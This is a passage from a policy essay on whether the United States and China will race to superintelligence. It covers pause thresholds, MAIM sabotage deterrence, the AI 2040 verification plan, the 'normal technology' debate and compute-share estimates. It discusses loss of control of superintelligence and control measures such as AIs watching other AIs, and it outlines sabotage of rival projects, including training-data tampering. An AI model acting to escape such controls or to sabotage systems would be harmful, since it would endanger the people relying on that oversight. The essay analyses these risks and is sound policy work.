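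C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × L − 1,

where W is the share of the benefits that only the winner gets and L is the country's own chance of losing if both make the same choice. The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for three different leads, with the winner taking everything:

| Lead (D) | Leader pauses if follower pauses | Follower pauses if leader pauses | Leader pauses even if follower races | Follower pauses even if leader races |
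|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | At any cost | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

With a lead of 0.1, both countries race if C is below 2.8. Between 2.8 and 4.3, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 4.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then prefers to pause too.

With a lead of 0.2 and a cost between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A wider lead makes the leader more willing to be careful, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect, but the follower less willing, as their critics expect. Reducing what the winner takes does more to get both countries to pause. With a lead of 0.1, cutting the winner's take, W, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the follower's threshold from 2.8 to about 1.7. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it to 1.2, because neither side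 can count on a sprint succeeding.

Whether governments race depends heavily on how they compare catastrophe with defeat. A government that thinks domination by a rival would be as bad as extinction puts C at zero when the winner takes everything. If both governments think this way, they race at all three leads in the table. The states in Katzke and Futerman's argument come close to this view, since they treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. That argument depends on the risks of war and tyranny making winning less attractive, whereas Roussel and colleagues' argument depends on governments fearing extinction much more than defeat.

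Roussel and colleagues think that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control. They point to a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, which has shown little such fear. The 15% risk of catastrophe is also uncertain, since it comes from surveys in which AI researchers disagreed widely. In addition, the two countries in the model choose only once, although real governments could change course as they learned more.

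### If the rival will not stop

If a rival will not stop, restraint may let it win. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that considers defeat and loss of control equally bad will take the 10% risk. Katzke and Futerman accept this reasoning but do not treat the 20% as fixed. An agreement that let the United States check on China could reduce that chance, and restraint would become the safer choice once it fell below 10%.

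Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think no country is in that position, because its own choices affect what its rival does. By racing, the United States would signal to China that it had to race too, and would make it harder for either side to believe that restraint was possible. They also argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies let anyone download their leading models.

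Rendall and colleagues still thought in October 2026 that China was not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan does not prove that its government is racing, but public statements would not reveal a secret state project. China's apparent restraint is a reason to test whether it would accept a deal, but it is weak grounds for trusting China to comply without inspections.

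Racing would not reliably protect the United States. Rendall and colleagues point out that even if China did not attack first, Aschenbrenner's plan would require the United States to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American rules, or to overthrow it with tolerable losses.

They suggest that the United States could share what it learns about alignment, which it could do alone without falling behind. No country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for a similar reason. Sharing alignment research would not stop a rival from racing, but it would make the rival's victory less likely to end in disaster for everyone. It also fits Katzke and Futerman's position that a country can try to stay ahead in technology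 generally without racing to superintelligence.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A country can also try to stop its rival by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale when they wrote it. They argue that a country cannot accept a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because the rival can dominate everyone else if it succeeds and everyone is in danger if it loses control of the AI. They conclude that other countries will disable the project before it is finished, and that a government that expects this has little reason to start.

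A country would begin by spying on AI developers. It could then secretly sabotage a project, for example by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could openly attack cooling systems and power supplies with cyberweapons. It could then escalate to missile strikes on data centres or power plants, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

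In their view, this deterrence already exists, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get in.

They want governments to make deterrence safer by explaining in advance what they would attack and how, by putting large data centres far from cities, and by separating dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. A country that could credibly threaten sabotage could also demand inspections. They see the standoff as temporary and hope it will give both sides a reason to accept inspections. They think a treaty not backed by force would fail because armies want the capabilities it would ban.

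Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a rival to attack before it lets itself be dominated. Katzke and Futerman fear this attack, but Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the threat of it to prevent a race, because they think a government will see it coming and hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided. They think deterrence might allow time for cooperation, but that a mistaken attack could lead to nuclear war and that better algorithms will eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres. Others doubt that countries could carry out such threats.

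### A pause that both sides can check

The other remedy is an agreement that both sides can verify. Katzke and Futerman explain that such agreements are rare because inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance, but whatever they see may also help an enemy. Inspections work best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and that armies and businesses do not already use widely. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that look different from ordinary ones, and nobody would yet depend on its results.

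Their first claim is doubtful if AI does the research, because the chips that serve customers can also run automated researchers. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its chips are doing.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario for how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, partly by using on-site inspectors. The group calls the scenario Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, every country first declares its compute and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a system called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms.

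In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries would check on each other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the two governments would jointly control where new chips go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors and install monitoring equipment. The plan estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

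They calculate that a country that secretly used the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. On today's figures, China has at most a tenth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so it could hide at most about 30,000 this way. The United States could hide about nine times as many, so China would face the greater danger if both countries hid the same share of their chips.

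Companies would keep building AI, but only up to a shared limit on capability that the two governments raised together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant humans. They would keep these systems in guarded data centres, have other AIs watch them, and use them to work on alignment. When researchers were very confident of success, perhaps around 2040, governments would give aligned AIs control over nuclear weapons and other means of breaking the deal or seizing power. People would continue to make everyday policy. This is meant to prevent the tyranny that Katzke and Futerman warn about, but it makes everything depend on the researchers being right about alignment.

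Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, he says, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden projects would have more time to catch up, and cheaper computing would eventually let people build dangerous AI without a large data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets no such deadline and would hold back superintelligence until people could develop it safely. The paper concedes that its agreement would give up the American lead and might leak secrets to inspectors, but argues that racing is more dangerous.

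Plan A also covers the case where a rival leaves the agreement. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposes that both sides be able to destroy any compute added since the deal. Each could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war. He also expects projects using smuggled chips to fall behind the open ones, and estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

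Critics think the politics are harder than the inspections. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan makes compute visible without setting out how the two countries would make decisions together. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would attract China: access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier. Alexander agrees that China would gain from what he calls an enforced tie, since it is currently losing. He argues that the United States should accept one too, because it cannot control an intelligence explosion while the race continues.

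Kokotajlo's safeguard would not fully protect the United States if the deal failed. Each side could destroy the other's new chips, but Chinese researchers would still know the algorithms that American companies had published. The United States would keep most of its compute advantage but lose much of its research advantage. Washington would find that easier to accept if Parrack is right that the lead in compute matters more.

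## The case that no decisive gap will open

The case for keeping a lead and the case against racing both usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. Some people doubt this, for reasons that are often confused with one another. AI may change the world too slowly for a lead of a few months to matter. Rivals may learn from the leader fast enough to keep up. Or governments may not be trying to win the race these arguments describe. A person can hold any one of these doubts without the others.

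### From a better model to a changed world

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They describe three stages in which researchers improve AI methods, developers build products with them, and people and institutions adopt those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, so a sudden advance in methods does not cause a sudden change in its effects on society.

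Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. At first, factory owners replaced steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else. They gained much more once they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Some learning also has to happen in the real world. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because each round of driving had to be safe enough for real roads.

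Kapoor and Narayanan deny the fourth premise, that a small lead in AI research becomes a decisive one, but they do not need to deny the third, that AI research feeds on itself. In 2025 they thought AI would take over AI research gradually, but in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explained that little in their argument depends on this prediction. Many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote from July 2026, Narayanan accepted that self-improvement is achievable in the lab. He still rejected a race modelled on the Manhattan Project, because he thinks no single level of capability will unlock the economic benefits.

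If no decisive gap opens, there may be little to win in an AI race. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives electricity as an example. Edison got rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity.

Kapoor and Narayanan also weaken the fifth premise, that competitors will cut safety work. They point out that garment makers, steamboat operators and airlines once competed by neglecting safety, until regulators held them responsible for the consequences. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is easy to trace to the company responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that social media companies behaved worse, partly because their harms are hard to trace. A company that automates its own research in secret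 may be even harder to hold responsible.

### Where the speed limits bind least

AI research avoids most of these delays. It happens largely on computers, inside companies that know how to use AI and don't need permission to try a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users determine how soon AI matters, and that the important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Hospitals could take decades to adopt AI without delaying an intelligence explosion.

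The AI Futures Project also doubts that the limits on learning are fixed. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only show how inefficiently AI learned from experience. The project agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that there may be no single moment when self-improvement begins, but it expects even gradual change to be very fast.

Progress in 2026 has mostly supported this reply. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code and, according to Amodei, is speeding up its own development. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that automation would expand each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. In May, the sceptics Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an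 operating system from a single prompt for about $900, because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google had not released the code. But they agreed that teams of agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

Narayanan still has doubts about research because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and creativity is hard to verify. AI has since proved famous conjectures in mathematics, which suggests it is more original than he thought in July. But a computer can check a proof, while nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction deserves a year of a company's chips. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. The amount of friction remains disputed.

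Outside AI companies, the normal-technology view has held up better. Clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI designs the drug. Reliability is another obstacle. A business can use an agent that is right 70% of the time if it always succeeds at the same tasks, but has to check everything if the failures are unpredictable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

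This is a good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would quickly make one country's economy dominant, but a much weaker reason to doubt a sudden military advantage. The 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They conclude that society should strengthen its defences, but a country with much better AI might attack before its rival had done so. Factories would still have to build new missiles and drones, so the danger of a sudden advantage is greatest in cyberwarfare.

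### The leader's choice: sell or withhold

A lead also has to last to be decisive, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that leads in AI are hard to protect. Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI, however, are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that other states can match the best models within months. The need for advanced chips is also an obstacle, and they accept that a country might restrict chip exports to stay ahead, but they think such controls do much less to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

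Self-improvement might even make a lead easier to copy. Suppose a company builds model A, uses A to help build B, uses B to help build C, and then sells access to C. A rival can use C to help build D without paying to develop A or B, and if it works quickly, it takes the lead. The better C is at AI research, the more the rival gains from buying access.

People who expect no decisive gap accept that AI speeds up AI research but deny that the leader keeps the benefit. Whether the rival catches up depends on what the leader does with its best models. If it sells them, it earns money for chips and staff but gives competitors an automated researcher and answers they can use to train their own models. If it keeps them to itself, it gives up that money, and its customers may go to a domestic competitor that is still selling.

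The leader has options between selling full access to its best model and selling nothing. It can use its best model internally and sell a weaker one, or sell models that excel at one narrow job. It can sell what the AI makes, such as a finished piece of software, without selling access to the AI. If automated research needs a lot of compute, the leader can also limit how much each customer uses. OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of some models so that competitors could not train on it.

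Forbidding customers to build rival models is unlikely to be enough, given the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic describes. None of these measures helps if a rival steals the model itself.

### When the leader stops selling

Keeping a model private gives its developer a bigger advantage when progress is fast. Suppose the leader always waits three months before selling its newest model. If AI made research ten times faster, that delay would put its customers behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A rival could still learn from the model it bought, but the leader would already have a better one.

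An explosion would also make it easier for a company to stop selling access to its AI. A software-driven explosion requires no new chips, so a company with enough cash could do without customers for a few months. A company that uses half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could roughly double its research compute by moving those chips to research.

The company could not keep this up for years, because it would need money for electricity, staff and new chips, and its investors would want a return. Leaks are therefore a strong reason to expect followers to keep up in a slow explosion, but a weak one if the explosion takes months.

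The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warned in 2025 that the American government and leading companies were rapidly moving towards closed development, in which the public would not get the most advanced systems. Comparisons of released models put China only months behind, but they cannot measure the gap between unreleased models.

Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that if AI can speed up its own development, the gap between the leading countries and followers such as India, Japan and South Korea could widen until the followers can never catch up. But he counts China as one of the two leaders, so his argument is a better reason to expect two AI powers than one.

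If leaks let rivals keep up, nobody would dominate, and the rivals could check each other's power. But leaks would not slow an intelligence explosion or make it safe, and everyone would be in the tight race that Aschenbrenner fears most.

### What China is trying to win

Sceptics of the race between states deny part of the fifth premise. A government does not need to cut safety work to beat a rival to superintelligence if the rival is not trying to build it. In *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings in March 2026, the China specialist Kyle Chan argues that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese companies compete to do more with less compute, get more people and businesses to use AI, and build it into physical machines. They do this partly in response to shortages and partly to follow government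 policy. In his April testimony to a House committee, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, he said that Chinese policymakers' goal is not AGI.

If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the benefits of AI come from using it widely, China has chosen a sensible strategy, and America's compute advantage matters less than it seems. But China may have chosen to compete on the wrong thing if a software-driven intelligence explosion comes first.

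There was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence when American officials began to act on that belief. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mateusz cites, the 2024 congressional report that called for a Manhattan Project gave no evidence that China's government wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz thinks the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as one major priority among many and cares mostly about specific applications. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh blames American promoters for the story that China is racing.

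Companies with something to sell helped spread that story. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that countries have less reason than companies to neglect safety. A country that builds unsafe nuclear power stations suffers most of the harm from accidents itself, and there was never an arms race in nuclear power. They think most uses of AI are similar. The comparison works for a badly tested medical AI tool, but not for an AI that escapes its makers' control and spreads across borders.

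China's intentions are also less clear than some critics suggest. The Cairo Review says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. Segal's argument suggests that this offers limited reassurance, because China has spent a decade speeding the transfer of civilian technology to its armed forces and the Party is firmly in charge. A company that makes shopping assistants could be working on a state project within a year.

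### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Belief in an AI race can create one, even if the belief was mistaken at first. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly because it feared that China would reach AGI first. China has responded by restricting exports of critical minerals, and Huawei is trying to rebuild the chip supply chain at home. American officials can then cite these efforts as proof that China is racing, a cycle the Cairo Review calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

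Mateusz points out that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki drove the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear weapons. A public American project to dominate through AI could have a similar effect on China, whatever China wants now.

The race could be dangerous even if neither government were close to superintelligence. The Cairo Review argues that the main risk may be one side's belief that the other is ahead. Secrecy makes it harder to find out whether that belief is true. In 2017, Amodei warned that an AI race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

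If China has not committed to the race, there may still be time to persuade it not to join. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned, but many people in the American government and AI industry refuse to consider cooperation because they are convinced that the two countries are competing. Correcting that belief would make an agreement easier.

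AI companies would keep competing with each other even if China wanted AI only to improve its factories. As Narayanan notes, many of them openly say that they are racing towards self-improving AI.

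## How unequal compute is and what an advantage buys

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that the United States has far more compute than China. Estimates of the ratio range from about 5:1 to 14:1, mainly because they count different chips at different dates. How much the extra chips speed up research is even harder to estimate, since a country with nine times the compute does not make discoveries nine times as fast.

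### Owned, smuggled, rented and hosted

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, with the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

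To get these figures, Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mostly from financial reports, and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, news reports and analysts' research. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its 8-bit operations per second with an H100's, which ignores differences in memory and software. The figures also include chips that customers have received but not yet installed. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, probably only 12 to 16 million were running.

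The bigger problem with China's 5% is that it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. An April 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI based the estimate partly on journalists' interviews, sale contracts and photographs of the chips from the resale market inside China. Trade records also have suspicious gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the median is right, smuggled chips raise China's share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%.

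ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds rented chips and tries to count everything that Chinese companies can use:

| How China gets the compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
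| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the world's 20 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, was almost the same. Both could still be far off. News of the Supermicro smuggling case alone raised the median estimate for 2025 smuggling from 240,000 to 312,000. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the national total at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That would be about 800,000 H100-equivalents if officials counted 8-bit operations, and about twice as many if they counted 16-bit ones.

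Counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate how useful they are. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they are slow at arithmetic. But they move data in and out of memory very quickly, and ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than H100s for serving users.

Counting chips by location rather than ownership gives different shares. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched a database that combines customs records with estimates of China's own production, and updated it in November. According to the database, 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. AI Futures Project had estimated 75% and 15% for 2024. Location and ownership differ because American companies also build data centres abroad, and a Chinese company can use a data centre in Malaysia owned by others.

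| What the estimate covers | Date | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips in each country | 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| Chips by the country where they ended up | 2022 to 2026 | 7 to 1 |
| National compute, in the argument for pacing | October 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Compute each side could use if Washington tightened its controls | Forecast from May 2026 | 11 to 1 |
| Chips that the five hyperscalers and all Chinese companies own | End of 2025 | 14 to 1 |

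The 9 to 1 figure is Parrack's. The 11 to 1 figure, from Anthropic's May paper, assumes tighter American restrictions, so it is not a count of today's chips. The right measure depends on the question. Rented chips matter for what a Chinese developer can train this year, but in a crisis a government could cut off access to chips on its own territory, so location would matter more.

Comparing data centres by power makes China's shortfall in AI compute look much smaller than it is, because Chinese chips use more than twice as much power for the same amount of computing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 5% in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts.

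### Who can put the chips to work

American compute is divided among several companies, and frontier developers use less than half of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably over a million, and xAI (now part of SpaceX) between 600,000 and 700,000. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's chips. These four developers and Meta's AI lab together used less than half of the world's working AI compute. The rest runs, among other things, smaller companies' models, freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos.

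OpenAI and Anthropic also own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies chips to a competitor of its own AI lab.

The two companies' share is growing. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15% to 20% of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Well before they reached 80%, the companies would need the whole industry to build faster to sustain that growth, and spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

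These figures weaken Parrack's claim that each frontier American company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. ChinaTalk counts 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, and half of that is more than 80% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If China could use only the chips its companies officially own, OpenAI would still have needed about 30% of its compute to match half of them. That fraction has probably fallen since then, because OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but Parrack's claim depends on American companies' compute continuing to grow faster than China's total.

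China would also have to bring its chips together. CSIS thought that China could match American training runs on about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, provide a way to check this. They bought satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and counted the cooling units on the roofs. They used the size and type of the units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could draw. They found enough cooling for 286 megawatts across four buildings. They concluded that three of the four were running, because coloured smears suggested that cooling fans were turning and water vapour hung over one tower.

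Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the racks. They arrived at about 113,000 chips, nearly all of them Huawei's 910C, which does about three-quarters of the work of an H100. The campus therefore has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as many. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

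A broad search turned up only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. So China can fill a data centre of the size CSIS had in mind, but American companies have since built much larger ones. Chinese developers could still connect several sites or rent a large cluster abroad. Researchers may also have missed some Chinese sites, which is why a Federal Reserve note (2026) treats its own count of Chinese systems as a lower bound.

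### What could change the gap

The US government has tightened its export controls several times, and Nvidia has designed new chips to comply with them. After the first restrictions in October 2022, Nvidia sold chips to China that were nearly as fast at arithmetic as the banned ones but had slower chip-to-chip connections. The government banned those a year later. Nvidia then made the H20 for China and sold it until April 2025.

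The dispute in 2026 has been over the H200, a much stronger chip that Nvidia was preparing to export in April. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would roughly double the compute that ChinaTalk thinks China can use. Sales have not reached that scale. The American think tank IFP reports that Nvidia made 250,000 H200s for China and then moved production capacity to newer chips, which American customers wanted. IFP argues that as long as factories are full, each exported H200 deprives the United States of more computing power than China gains, because the same capacity could have made a better chip.

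Smuggling and renting may now become harder. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that in November the American government and AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented outside China and distillation. Renting is the largest item in ChinaTalk's chip estimate. In October, before these moves, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a forecast from the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese companies' remote access would grow from one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

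Even that growth might not narrow the gap. The world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, it would grow from 20 million at the end of 2025 to about 135 million by the end of 2027, and 2.8 million would be only 2% of the total. But the number of chips a developer needs to train a given model doesn't depend on how many others have, so China could gain the ability to build dangerous AI while falling further behind.

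China's own chips will not close the gap soon. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are far weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty.

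Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* tracks the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that an AI chip needs besides its processor. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the chips Huawei makes this year will have high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories, and half of all the chips it makes this year will use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply would raise this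 to 11%, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

As China makes more memory, the weakness of its processors will matter more. Because Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei tries to compensate by linking many weak chips together. It plans to ship systems with 8,192 linked chips, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Huawei's systems may work well for some tasks, but data has to cross more shared connections and the software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia's.

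Electricity is China's main advantage. Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe a vast expansion of Chinese power generation that could help narrow the gap. Plentiful power lets Huawei run inefficient chips at a scale that would be hard to power elsewhere. But electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips, so it will matter more if chips become easier to get and the United States runs short of power.

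American companies also spend more on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese companies would probably have less compute than American ones even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

Forecasts differ most about the years after 2028. AI Futures Project expected China's share to stay at about 15% through 2027. Europe 2031 forecasts about 15% for China and just under 70% for the United States in 2031, measured in gigawatts. If Chinese chips stayed as inefficient as they are today, 15% of the power would provide only 6% or 7% of the computing. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or at most 18% of what it expects Nvidia to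 make in 2028. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* sees a very serious chance that China will overtake the United States after 2030 if it learns to build the most advanced chipmaking machines and the United States runs short of electricity. Both would be large changes, but neither is impossible within a decade.

### From more chips to faster research

Doubling the number of chips less than doubles the speed of research. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and their supply of good ideas does not double with the number of chips.

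A power law is a simple way to describe this. It assumes that

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^e,

where the exponent e measures how well extra compute turns into extra research speed. If e is 1, twice the compute means twice the speed. If e is 0, extra chips make no difference. At 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good AI. Dividing the logarithm of 1.9 by the logarithm of 3.5 gives an e of 0.51, so his estimate amounts to taking a square root. Other values of e give quite different results:

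| Compute advantage | Speed if e = 0.3 | Speed if e = 0.5 | Speed if e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 7 times | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 9 times | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 14 times | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The value of e affects the speed ratio more than most disputed differences in chip counts do. At an e of 0.5, moving from a 7-to-1 advantage to a 9-to-1 advantage raises the speed ratio from 2.6 to 3.0. With a 9-to-1 advantage, moving e from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the ratio from 1.9 to 4.7.

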